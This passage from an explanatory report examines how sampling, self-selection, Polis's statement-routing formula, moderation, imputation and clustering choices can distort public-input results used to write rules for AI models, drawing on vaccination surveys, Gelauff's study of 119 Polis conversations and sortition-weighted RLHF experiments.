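| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 per week | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | 17 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margin of error was too small to see on a chart, so the estimate looked very precise even though it was wrong. The smallest survey's 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

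Demographics explain only part of the difference. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and people with a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that partisanship and rural residence contributed, but neither survey recorded partisanship.

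They also reweighted one March wave of Axios–Ipsos using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This raised its overestimate from 1 point to 2, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high then, so most of Axios–Ipsos's advantage came from how it recruited people. Ipsos provides tablets and internet access to panel members who have none at home, although they were only about 1% of the sample.

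Part of the explanation is when self-selection begins. For a given ρ, the error relative to a random sample's grows with the square root of the size of the population in which people select themselves. If the Ipsos panel is representative and half of those invited respond, that population is just the people invited, about 2,000. In an opt-in panel, self-selection begins when people decide whether to sign up, so the population is close to the entire adult public.

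*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports the same pattern in India, where the international version of the Facebook survey had about 25,000 respondents and an average error of 37 points, compared with 14 points for a survey of about 2,700. But small surveys aren't always accurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized US surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, and that 24 of those 29 were too high.

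The Facebook survey's operators replied to an earlier draft of the US study. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that they designed it to detect trends and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias is stable. The survey ranked US states by vaccination rate poorly in March 2021, when the states were hard to tell apart. By early May, its rank correlation with the official figures had reached 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculate that by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to do as well.

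This matters for public input because a consensus list also ranks statements by support. If self-selection raised support for every statement by the same amount, the order would stay the same. But the Facebook survey asked the same question in every state, while each statement about AI is a different question, so self-selection may affect each one differently. For example, people who follow AI news might be unusually supportive of a rule about resisting attempts to trick the model but have ordinary views on politeness. If they were overrepresented, the order could change.

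### A group too small to find

Recruitment affects a bridging score in a particular way, because group-aware consensus (GAC) takes no account of how large the groups are. Take an invented population with three opinion groups and two statements:

| Group | Share of population | Agree with X | Agree with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| B | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Overall, 80% of people support X and 70% support Y, so X would win a simple vote. If the software finds all three groups, X scores 0.14 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2) and Y scores 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Group C's opposition to X puts Y ahead, although C is only a tenth of the population.

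Now suppose C's members rarely take part. Of 1,000 participants, 640 belong to A, 340 to B and only 20 to C, and the clustering algorithm puts those 20 in with B. In the merged group, 77% agree with X. The score for X is now 0.69 (0.9 × 0.77) and the score for Y is 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). X ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind, because C no longer has the protection of being scored as a separate group.

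In a project the size of Collective Constitutional AI, a community that makes up 3% of the public would have about 30 participants, or 15 if its members were half as likely as other people to join. With 14% of possible votes cast, those 15 people would together cast about two votes on a typical statement.

According to Gelauff, Polis also generally leaves participants out of the grouping if they cast fewer than seven votes, unless they answered every available statement. At least a quarter of the participants in Gelauff's data cast six or fewer votes in their first session, and few people came back for a second. This is mainly a risk with open links, since Collective Constitutional AI asked participants for 40 votes, well above the minimum.

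One remedy is to recruit more people from small communities than their share of the population. This would give those communities extra influence in a simple vote, but not under GAC if they form their own group, because the score ignores group size. If they end up in a larger group, the extra recruits do shift that group's agreement rate. Organisers also have to guess in advance which communities think differently.

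### Demographic weighting

Organisers can instead correct the demographic mix after the vote. They give each participant a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people without a degree are 70% of adults but 50% of participants, each of them counts as 1.4 people, and each graduate counts as 0.6.

Unequal weights make estimates noisier. The usual approximation is:

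effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + variance of the weights)

The weights here have an average of 1 and a variance of 0.16, so 1,000 participants give about as much precision as 862 equally weighted ones. In the Household Pulse survey, where the raw sample was far more educated than the public, weighting cut the effective sample size by a factor of 4.4 to 4.8. That reduction doesn't account for the bias that remained after weighting.

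Weighting participants affects a bridging score less than it affects a simple majority. Doubling the weight of everyone in one opinion group doesn't change that group's agreement rate, so it doesn't change GAC. Weights affect the score only if they change the mix of people within a group or the way the algorithm forms the groups. Weighting also can't add opinions that nobody in the sample holds, and counting 15 people as 30 still captures the opinions of only 15.

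### Sortition

Organisers of citizens' assemblies use sortition, which is random selection under quotas, to draw a balanced panel from a skewed pool of volunteers. They record each volunteer's traits, set a minimum and maximum number of panel members for each category, and hold a lottery among the panels that meet all the limits. Some volunteers are easier to fit into such a panel than others, so their chances of selection differ. The LEXIMIN method chooses the lottery that makes the smallest individual chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

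Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to AI training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a family of methods that train a model on people's choices between responses. Their data came from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' preferences and demographics. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could satisfy the quotas had 145 members.

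They then trained four versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model, on different parts of the data:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 |
| One panel drawn by sortition | 145 | 5,737 |

GPT-5.2 compared the models using the 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI. It wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times. At the largest size, 8 billion parameters, the panel model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8% of comparisons and the US-subset model in 57.6%. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0%. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes tested.

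The panel's large lead is hard to attribute to representativeness. Training on a panel has the same objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, as weighted training on everyone, yet the weighted model gained only two points over an even split. The models trained on the two small datasets also both beat those trained on the two large ones. Every model received the same number of training updates, so training repeated each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times but used each comparison in the full dataset only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the two small-data models with fewer updates and got the same ranking, but this still used the panel's data about 12 times. They drew only one panel, so its particular members may also have affected the result.

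Comparing weighted and unweighted training on everyone's ratings avoids most of these problems and suggests a small benefit from weighting. But the weighting also stopped prolific raters from counting for more, which could account for some of the gain. The panel matched US demographics, but it wasn't a sample of Americans, because only 56 of its 145 members were in the US.

### What quotas can't correct

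A quota corrects only the traits it covers, usually one at a time. A panel can have the right number of women and of people over 65 but no women over 65. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

The larger problem is that people with the same demographics differ in whether they volunteer. Two women may share an age, income and region, but one enjoys discussing chatbots while the other distrusts them and ignores the invitation. Either woman would fill the same quota. If distrust also affects which rules they would support, the absent woman's votes are missing not at random (MNAR), and weighting by age, gender, income or region won't recover them. Sortition has the same limit because it selects only from people who entered the pool.

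Organisers can at least check for this kind of skew by asking a question that a good random survey has already asked. Pew, for example, has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. If participants are much more excited than the public, the sample is skewed in a way that demographic quotas would not reveal, and organisers could also weight by that answer. The US survey panel AP-NORC has done something similar since June 2021, weighting its COVID-19 surveys to match the official vaccination rate. Such weighting removes the error on the benchmark question, but improves other answers only as far as they are related to it.

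## Which statements people see and answer

Most of the blanks in a participant's row are for statements that Polis never showed them. Participants have to respond to each statement before Polis shows them another, so unless they reload the page, they can see at most one statement per visit and leave it unanswered. Someone who votes on 33 of 128 statements and then closes the page leaves 95 blanks, at least 94 of which are for statements they never saw.

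The statements a person sees and answers depend on the order in which Polis chooses them, how long the person stays, and which statements exist at the time.

### 119 Polis conversations

Anyone can host Polis, so nobody keeps a full list of the conversations people have run on it. For the study introduced in the previous section, Gelauff searched the web for mentions of Polis conversations, downloaded every published export, and removed duplicates and demonstrations, which left 271 conversations. Gelauff then dropped 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear voting period, and eight for other reasons, including doubts about the votes, leaving 119.

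The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, ran for 11 days and collected 32.5 votes per participant. A conversation with the median number of participants, statements and votes (10,449) would have an observation rate of about 25%, compared with 14% for Collective Constitutional AI. The collection includes only Polis conversations with public exports, so it isn't a random sample, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119.

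Participation was very uneven. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, while the most active tenth cast 136 or more. Only 8.5% came back after a break of at least an hour, although lost cookies may hide some returns.

Gelauff also found a small sign that voting against the majority takes more effort. People took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed, on statements of similar length and controversy. The difference appeared in 153 of 155 conversations. These response times come only from people who voted, so they can't show whether others closed the page at the same point.

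### The routing formula

Polis chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, the platform developers' own account of their method, give the weight of each statement, and Gelauff found the same formula in the source code:

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

- **S** is the number of votes the statement has received, including passes.
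- **a** is its estimated agreement rate, (agree votes + 1) ÷ (S + 2). This term favours statements that could become points of consensus.
- **p** is its estimated pass rate, (passes + 1) ÷ (S + 2). Statements that many people pass on come up less often.
- **E**, or extremity, measures how much the statement helps to tell participants apart. Polis draws a two-dimensional map of opinion, and E is the distance from its centre to the place where someone would land if their only vote was to agree with this statement.
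- **The last term** is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and approaches 1.

Squaring the product widens the differences in priority between statements. The chance that a participant sees a statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of the available statements they haven't voted on.

The table shows the priority of a statement after different sets of votes, with extremity set to zero in every row:

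| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 10 agree | 6.35 |
| 5 agree, 5 disagree | 1.89 |
| 5 agree, 5 pass | 0.56 |
| 10 disagree | 0.05 |
| 10 pass | 0.0004 |

The formula strongly favors statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepts has 121 times the priority of one that everyone rejects, because their estimated agreement rates are 11/12 and 1/12 and the formula squares the ratio between them. After thirty votes, the accepted statement has 961 times the priority. Extremity (E) can offset part of this difference. After ten votes, a statement with five agree votes and five disagree votes would match the one everyone accepts if its value of 1 + E were about 1.8 times as large, which is plausible because divisive statements tend to separate people on the map.

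Showing a universally rejected statement less often does little harm, since it would not make a consensus list anyway. But Polis starts adjusting how often it shows a statement after only a handful of votes. Suppose 60% of participants would agree with a statement and the rest would disagree. There is about a 9% chance that at most one of its first five voters agrees. Its priority would then be at most a quarter of what it would have been if the expected three had agreed, so it would collect further votes slowly and its agreement rate would stay too low for a long time. If unusually many of the first five agree instead, the statement collects votes quickly and its agreement rate falls back towards 60%. Among equally popular statements, some can therefore look unpopular at the end only because too many of their first few voters happened to disagree.

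Early passes lower a statement's priority even more, because a pass raises p and lowers a at the same time. If three of the first five voters pass and two agree, the statement has one-sixteenth of the priority it would have had if all five had agreed. The Polis team treats frequent passes as a sign of unclear or irrelevant wording. But according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, the team is still debating whether people also pass on expert statements because of the technical language. This is a particular risk for rules about AI, where a sensible statement about how a model should handle conflicting instructions, for example, could confuse its first few readers.

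The weights don't depend on how a participant has voted, so two people who arrive at the same moment with the same statements left to answer have the same chance of seeing each one, even if they disagree about everything. This is a big advantage over the online-radio service in the study by Marlin and colleagues, which picked songs to suit each listener. Routing mainly changes how many votes a statement gets, but it also indirectly affects who casts them. Someone who casts ten votes sees mostly high-priority statements, while someone who casts a hundred also reaches the rest. Low-priority statements therefore get an unusually large share of their votes from very active participants, whose opinions may differ from those of other participants.

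The formula also counts votes without regard to opinion group. A statement with 80 votes gets almost no novelty bonus, even if only three of those votes came from the smallest group, which is far too few for a reliable bridging score.

Other routing rules would make missing votes depend more on the participant. On Agora, a platform inspired by Polis, people choose which statements to answer. Polis developers' notes on the code describe an optional rule that draws some statements from topics the participant has selected. Under either rule, people who care about a subject would supply most of the votes on it.

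### Arrival time and moderation

Small and colleagues point out that people who arrive later have more statements to choose from, and that early statements have more time to collect votes. The novelty bonus helps new statements catch up among people who are still voting, but people who have left won't see them. In the Aufstehen conversation, 26% of the votes came in the first 24 hours, so statements added after that could not receive any of those votes.

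Organisers often invite people in waves, such as members of one association first and the general public a week later. A statement submitted by the second wave would then have few votes from the first, which can skew the results if the two groups think differently.

Moderation can delay a statement further. Under strict moderation, which about half of the conversations used, participants don't see a new statement until the organiser approves it. Under permissive moderation, they can see it at once, and the organiser can remove it later. If most participants come on the first evening and the organiser reviews submissions the next morning, strict moderation has much the same effect as submitting the statement a day late.

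Many submitted statements never reach other participants. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by how many statements they offered, participants submitted 37,366 statements. Organisers approved 38%, rejected 45% and left 17% undecided. A few large conversations dominate these totals, and the rejection rate in a typical conversation was lower.

Removing bad statements helps fill the rest of the vote matrix. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* gives the example of someone posting that they are on the bus and looking at the sky. If that statement stayed up, a thousand people might each use a vote to pass on it. Small and colleagues accept that moderation can also introduce bias, and say that Polis relies on well-meaning moderators to avoid it.

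In Gelauff's data, organisers seem on the whole to have removed confusing statements more than controversial ones. The study compared 1,212 rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes with other statements from the same conversation that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements had 9.3 points less agreement, mostly because their share of passes was 6.7 points higher, and they did not have clearly more disagreement. This evidence covers only statements that people voted on before the organiser removed them. Strict moderation usually removes a statement before anyone votes, so there are no votes to show whether it was confusing, unpopular or merely inconvenient.

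Correcting a statement also loses votes. Organisers can't edit a statement after it goes live, so to fix a typo they have to reject it and submit a new version, which starts with no votes. Anyone who voted on the old version and then left has no vote on the new one. Gelauff looked for signs of this by comparing statements that organisers added mid-conversation with earlier and later statements from participants. Of the organisers' additions, 9.8% were near-duplicates of an earlier statement and 0.2% of a later one. Some pairs may be coincidences, but the difference suggests that organisers rewrite participants' statements.

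### Votes that authors never cast

Some filled cells are doubtful too. When a participant submits a statement, Polis automatically records an agree vote from them, without asking.

Gelauff tested how often authors might disagree with their own statements. The test predicted each author's vote on a new statement from their votes on earlier ones, using the correlations between other people's votes on the earlier statements and on the new one. If people who voted like the author tended to reject the new statement, the test predicted that the author would too. Of 14,105 statements by participants, 6,980 had enough shared voters for a prediction, and the test predicted disagreement for 18.5% of those.

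That doesn't mean 18.5% of the automatic votes are wrong, because authors can hold views that are unusual for people like them, and the test is weak. Most authors presumably agree with what they write, yet on average the test predicted only slightly more support for an author's own statement than for the next statement the author voted on. Still, some people may well submit a statement they don't agree with, to see how others react or to put an opposing view into words.

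One extra vote makes little difference to a statement with 79 votes, the median in Gelauff's data. It matters more inside a small opinion group. If two of four members agree with a statement, Polis estimates the group's agreement rate at 50%, or (2 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2). If the statement's author is also in the group, their automatic agree vote raises the estimate to 57%, or (3 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2). Analysts can easily remove these votes because the export lists each statement's author. Organisers could avoid the problem by having the platform ask authors to vote on their own statements.

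### Conversations people can finish

Gelauff's conversations fall into two main types. In the 48 that Gelauff calls exhaustible, participants tended to answer most of the available statements. Another 64 were open-ended, with far more statements than most people would answer.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Votes by the median participant, first session | 33 | 27 |
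| Time spent by the median participant | 226 seconds | 226 seconds |
| Share of available statements answered | 93% | 15% |

The number of available statements is an estimate, because the exports don't record when organisers approved or removed a statement. For 4% of participants in exhaustible conversations, the estimate was lower than the number of votes they cast. The difference between 93% and 15% is much too large to be explained by errors in the estimate.

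People spent the same time in both types and cast slightly more votes when they could finish. Polis shows how many statements remain, so people may keep going when the end is within reach. Gelauff presents this as a hypothesis because the organisers, topics and participants also differed. Across all the conversations, though, those with 10% more statements had about 2% more votes per person. In both comparisons, the number of votes changed far less than the number of statements. If the 2% figure held for larger changes, doubling the number of statements would raise votes per person by about 14% and cut the observation rate by over 40%.

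Routing hardly matters for someone who answers every statement, because it affects only when they see each one. But the 93% figure refers to the statements available during that person's visit. Thirty-three votes is less than 40% of the 85 statements in the median exhaustible conversation, which include late and rejected statements. A short list of statements also leaves less room for the public's own proposals, which are the main reason to use Polis instead of an ordinary survey.

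By this measure, Collective Constitutional AI was open-ended, with about 38 votes per person on 275 statements. It limited the growth of the list by requiring participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, although at the start, voting on all 21 seed statements was enough.

The minimum also meant that everyone who wrote a statement had cast a useful number of votes. But it gives people who stay longer more control over what everyone else votes on. That was a small problem in a project that asked its recruits for 40 votes anyway. In Gelauff's conversations, where the median first session had 28 votes, the same rule would have stopped over half of participants from proposing anything on their first visit.

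### The case for logging what people saw

Missing votes are easiest to correct for when they result from routing, the server's choice of which statements to show each participant. The server calculates the chance of showing each statement before the participant votes. If it saved that probability, analysts could use it for inverse-probability weighting without having to guess at response rates. A vote collected after a statement's priority had dropped would then count for more than an earlier one. Other losses are harder to correct for because nobody knows how likely a person who distrusts AI was to ignore an invitation, or how likely a participant was to quit over a statement they disliked.

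Weighting requires that every available statement have some chance of appearing, and the formula ensures this because the added 1s and 2s keep every priority above zero. Weighting still can't correct for people who left early because of their opinions. But with a log, analysts could at least find the last statement each of them saw and check whether some statements drive people away.

Polis exports don't record which statements people saw or how likely they were to see them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* describes a vote log and a file of statement totals, and neither has a field for this information.

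Analysts can reconstruct part of it by using the times of the votes to work out how many agree votes and passes a statement had at any moment. Extremity is harder to reconstruct because it depends on the opinion map at that moment, and the export keeps only the final map. For the same reason, nobody can reproduce Polis's exact opinion groups from an export. The export also omits the times of moderation decisions, so analysts don't know exactly which statements were in the lottery at a given moment. Gelauff had to assume that a statement became available around the time someone other than its author first voted on it.

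In older documentation, Polis advises organisers to export data regularly during a conversation if they need exact records of its earlier states, which would fill some of the gaps. Gelauff recommends that platforms record what they show participants, the probabilities at the time, and changes to the settings.

### The routing error of 2025–26

Even probabilities reconstructed perfectly from the formula can be wrong, because the software may not have followed it. Gelauff found that a bug made routing uniform between March 2025 and July 2026, so every available statement was equally likely to come next. (Routing was also uniform before January 2018, by design.) Weighting votes from those 16 months by the published formula would have added a bias instead of removing one. This is a good reason to log the probabilities the server actually used.

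Such an error is easy to miss because participants still get a steady supply of statements. Polis developers' notes describe one way it can happen. The server gives a weight of 1 to any statement without a calculated priority, so if all the priorities are missing, the lottery gives every statement the same chance. The notes don't identify this as the cause of the 2025–26 bug.

Gelauff found that 29% of votes on organisers' opening statements were disagreements, compared with 17% on participants' statements. Weighted routing could produce this gap, because participants' statements that draw early disagreement soon stop collecting votes. But organisers may also write more provocative statements, or participants may prefer to propose things others will like. The bug created a natural experiment, because if routing is the main cause, the gap should be smaller in conversations that ran during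 the bug.

Gelauff suggests this comparison but doesn't carry it out. Someone would first have to find out which conversations the bug affected, since many organisations run their own copies of Polis and may have updated them at different times. The topics and organisers also changed between periods. Conversations that were open when the bug appeared or disappeared would allow a closer comparison, but few would qualify because most conversations lasted less than three weeks. A platform could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning half the participants in a conversation to weighted routing and the rest to uniform routing.

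## How opinion groups are formed and how easily they change

Polis doesn't ask participants which side they are on. It works out the opinion groups from their votes and updates them while the conversation is running. Small and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Code each vote as a number: 1 for agree, 0 for pass and −1 for disagree.
2. Leave out participants with fewer than seven votes.
3. Fill each blank with the average vote on that statement.
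4. Turn each participant's row of votes into a point on a two-dimensional map.
5. Move participants who answered few statements further from the centre of the map.
6. Sort the points into two, three, four and five groups, and find the number that separates them best.
7. Switch to a new number of groups only after it has come out best four times in a row.

### The seven-vote filter

Polis leaves out people with few votes because they would otherwise bunch up in the middle of the map. Small and colleagues call the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and say they chose it from experience. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls it a "magic number" that is sometimes higher than seven votes.

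The filter can remove many participants. In 2015, the Taiwanese consultation process vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, but only 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote filter, a loss of nearly two in five. Moderation cut the list from nearly 200 statements to 98, which may have pushed some people below seven votes.

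People who leave after five votes aren't placed in an opinion group, so their votes don't count towards any group's agreement rate. If they left because they disliked the first few statements, the groups underrepresent that reaction.

### Filling the blanks

Mean imputation replaces a missing value with an average. The toy matrix in the first section shows this, if we ignore the seven-vote filter. Statement 3, about individual liberty, has one agree vote, two disagree votes and a pass, so its average is −0.25. Ben and Finn left it blank, so Polis would give each of them −0.25. Statement 4, about marginalised communities, has only two votes, both agree. Its average is 1, so Polis would fill in a full agree for everyone else, including Eve and Finn, the two members of the smaller group.

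Polis uses these values only to draw the map and doesn't count them as votes when it calculates agreement rates. But they still affect who ends up in which group.

Mean imputation ignores a person's other votes. Finn voted like Eve on statement 2, and Eve agreed with statement 3, so a reasonable guess is that Finn would agree too. Mean imputation instead fills in the average of −0.25, which is closer to disagreement. Matrix completion, described earlier, would use such patterns in the votes.

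The average can also be wrong if opinions affect who votes. In the earlier example, 40% of 1,000 people agreed with a statement, but it received 120 agree votes and 60 other votes. If the other 60% of people disagreed, the true average would be −0.2, but the recorded average would be 0.33. Polis would therefore fill the 820 blanks with mild agreement, although most participants disagreed.

### The opinion map

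Polis draws the map with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which participants' votes differ most. PCA gives each statement a weight, called a loading. Statements that split people along the main division have large loadings, and statements that everyone accepts have loadings near zero. A participant's position on the first axis is:

position = sum over all statements of loading × (vote − average vote)

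PCA then finds a second axis, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

In the Uber conversation, the first axis separated opponents of Uber from supporters and captured 22% of the variation in votes. The second mostly reflected attitudes to regulation and captured 6.2%. The map therefore left out about 72% of the variation. Much of that was probably individual quirks, but a community that differed from everyone else mainly along a third axis wouldn't show up on the map, so the later steps couldn't find it, however many of its members voted.

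Subtracting the average makes a pass different from a blank. Suppose a popular statement has an average vote of 0.8. A pass counts as 0, which is 0.8 below the average, so it moves the person who passed part of the way towards the people who reject the statement. If someone never saw the statement, their blank is filled with the average, so it doesn't move them.

### People with few votes land near the centre

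Polis fills in each missing vote with the average and then subtracts that average, which leaves zero. It therefore calculates a participant's position only from the statements they answered.

Suppose someone answers a quarter of the statements, those statements have average loadings, and the person would have voted just as consistently on the rest. Before any correction, they are placed a quarter as far from the centre as if they had answered every statement. To compensate, Polis multiplies the distance by √(C ÷ Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number this participant answered. Here the multiplier is √4, or 2, so they still end up only half as far from the centre as if they had answered them all.

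| Share of statements answered | Distance before correction | Multiplier | Distance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 14% (the average in Collective Constitutional AI) | 0.14 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.22 |

Position on the map therefore partly reflects activity. Two people with identical opinions land in different places if one of them votes for longer.

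Multiplying by C ÷ Cp, without the square root, would restore the full distance on average. Small and colleagues tried this and found it too aggressive early on, because it extrapolates a lot from someone's first few votes. With 275 statements, it would multiply the position of someone who had cast seven votes by 39, so a single unusual vote could move them across the map. The square root is too weak for people who consistently take one side, but it is about right for people whose votes follow no pattern, because those votes partly cancel out and the distance grows only with the square root of the number cast.

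This shrinkage tends to favour the larger group. The centre of the map is roughly the average position of all participants, so it lies closer to the larger group. Suppose the groups contain 65% and 35% of participants, as in the raw data from Collective Constitutional AI, and their average positions are 10 units apart. The centre is then 3.5 units from the larger group's average and 6.5 from the smaller group's. Polis puts people in the group whose average is nearest, so the boundary is halfway between the two averages, 1.5 units from the centre on the smaller group's side. A participant whose full set of votes would place them 2.8 units from the centre on that side belongs in the smaller group. If they answer only a quarter of the statements, they are placed 1.4 units from the centre and assigned to the larger group.

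### When the correction overshoots

The table assumes that people answer statements with average loadings, but Polis's weighted routing favours statements that separate participants, which have large loadings. If the first quarter of the statements someone answers accounts for 60% of their full distance, doubling that partial distance puts them at 1.2 times the true distance, so they look more extreme than they are.

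Small and colleagues concede that routing violates the assumption behind the correction, and describe their treatment of missing data as "somewhat ad hoc". The direction of the error depends on the software version. During the 2025–26 bug, when every statement was equally likely to come next, people with few votes should usually have been placed too close to the centre.

Small and colleagues found a different bug that weakened the correction by counting statements removed by moderators as if every participant had voted on them. In a project moderated as heavily as Collective Constitutional AI, which kept 275 of 1,127 statements, someone with 38 votes should get a multiplier of about 2.7. With the bug, it would be about 1.1 (√(1,127 ÷ 890)), which is almost no correction. The Polis developers planned to fix this after 2021, so it may not have affected the 2023 project.

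### Choosing the number of groups

Polis forms groups with k-means, a method that sorts points into a chosen number of groups, k:

1. Place k centres on the map.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

To save computing time, Polis first uses k-means to make 100 small clusters, then runs it again on those clusters to form between two and five opinion groups. It compares the results using the silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the next nearest one. For one person, it is:

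silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here, a is the person's average distance from members of their own group, and b is their average distance from members of the nearest other group. Someone with an a of 2 and a b of 5 scores 0.6. A score near 0 means the person is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means they are closer to another group than to their own. Polis chooses the number of groups with the highest average score.

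The silhouette compares groups, so it can't be calculated when everyone is in one group. As Gelauff points out, Polis considers only two to five groups. It will therefore divide even a population that has no real division. A finding that participants "split into two groups" isn't evidence of a split, because two is the lowest number Polis can select.

### Recomputing the groups from the final votes

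Each time Polis updates the groups, it starts from the axes, centres and number of groups it had before. It changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. These rules keep the map from changing constantly on participants' screens, but they also make the final groups depend on the order in which votes arrived, so two conversations with identical votes could end with different groups.

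Gelauff tested how much this matters by taking the final votes from 112 conversations and calculating the number of groups from scratch, with Polis's other settings unchanged. In 70 conversations, the result matched the number Polis had reported. It was higher in 33 and lower in nine.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis | Recomputed from the final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 3 | 18% | 13% |
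| 4 | 5% | 13% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |

In over a third of conversations, the reported number of groups depended on how the software had calculated it. Even when the recomputed number matches the reported one, the groups may have different members. Gelauff claims only that the recomputed numbers are different, not that they are more accurate.

The way Polis forms groups may explain the increases, although Gelauff doesn't test this. When there are fewer than 12 points to sort, Polis considers only two groups, so small conversations begin with two. The starting centres and the four-in-a-row rule then make Polis more likely to keep that number.

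PCA begins from a random guess. Gelauff repeated the calculation with six different guesses in each of 180 conversations, and the groups were identical in 97.8% of cases, so the random guess hardly matters when the votes stay the same. This result doesn't show whether the groups would change if the order of votes, the sample of people or the missing votes were different.

### Testing groups by resampling

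Resampling can show how sensitive the groups are to who took part. An analyst draws many random subsets of participants, forms groups in each, and checks whether people who were together before are still together. In *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), an overview of the theory, instability is the average difference between two such groupings:

instability = average distance between the groupings from two random samples

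One way to measure the distance between the two results is to match their group labels as closely as possible, then calculate the share of people whose group differs. If 80 out of 1,000 people switch groups, the distance is 8%.

The subsets have to be large enough to preserve any real groups, but different enough from each other to reveal instability. If each subset leaves out only three people, almost any method will look stable. For a Polis conversation, the analyst should also repeat every step for each subset, from filling the blanks onwards, because resampling only the points on the finished map would treat the map as certain. Deleting some recorded votes at random would also test sensitivity to blanks, but only to blanks unrelated to opinion.

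*Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* (2023) reports a test of how stable opinion groups were in public feedback about the city budget in Austin, Texas. The researchers used k-means to sort responses into three groups. When they resampled the data and grouped it again, an average of 98.6% of responses from 2020 and 96.7% from 2021 stayed in the same group. They also tried two and four groups, and chose three partly because it gave "the sharpest insights".

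An overall figure like 98.6% can hide an unstable small group. Hennig proposed checking each group separately, because some groups in a result can be very stable while others are extremely unstable. His method finds the most similar group in each resample and calculates the Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = number of people in both groups ÷ number of people in at least one of them

Suppose 1,000 people form groups of 800 and 200, and resampling moves 40 people from each group to the other. 92% of people keep their label. The large group's similarity is 0.90 (760 ÷ 840), but the small group's is only 0.67 (160 ÷ 240).

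Hennig's guidelines in R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* apply to the average over many resamples, ideally about 100:

| Average Jaccard similarity | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | There may be a pattern, but who belongs to the group is highly doubtful |
| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

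By this standard, the membership of the small group is highly doubtful. This is a serious problem for bridging because it gives the small group as much weight as the large one.

### Why a stable group can be false

Resampling can expose a bad grouping, but a stable result doesn't show that the groups exist. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál studied methods that score every possible grouping and pick the best. They proved that if a single grouping scores best, the result becomes perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not the data contain any groups.

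Their simplest example is a population spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with no gaps and so no natural groups. But if an analyst uses k-means to find two groups, the best solution is always to cut the line at one half, and for three groups, at one third and two thirds. With enough people, every sample gives almost the same cuts, so the result is stable for any number of groups.

Clustering is unstable when two or more solutions are equally good. Suppose a population has two equally large camps, far apart, and the analyst asks k-means for three groups. K-means has to split one of the camps, and because splitting either is equally good, it splits the left camp in some samples and the right camp in others. If one camp is slightly larger, splitting that camp is the single best solution, and with a big enough sample k-means finds it every time. The result is then stable, even though three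 is still the wrong number of groups. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetrical, Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is a poor guide to the number of groups.

von Luxburg later gave a more optimistic account of k-means as people actually use it. In practice, k-means starts from random centres and doesn't always find the best solution. When the analyst asks for too many groups, different starting points often split different camps, which makes the result unstable. With the right number it tends to be stable, and with too few it can be either. But the proof covered only two well-separated groups on a line, and von Luxburg presented the general version as a conjecture. It also assumes that well-separated groups exist.

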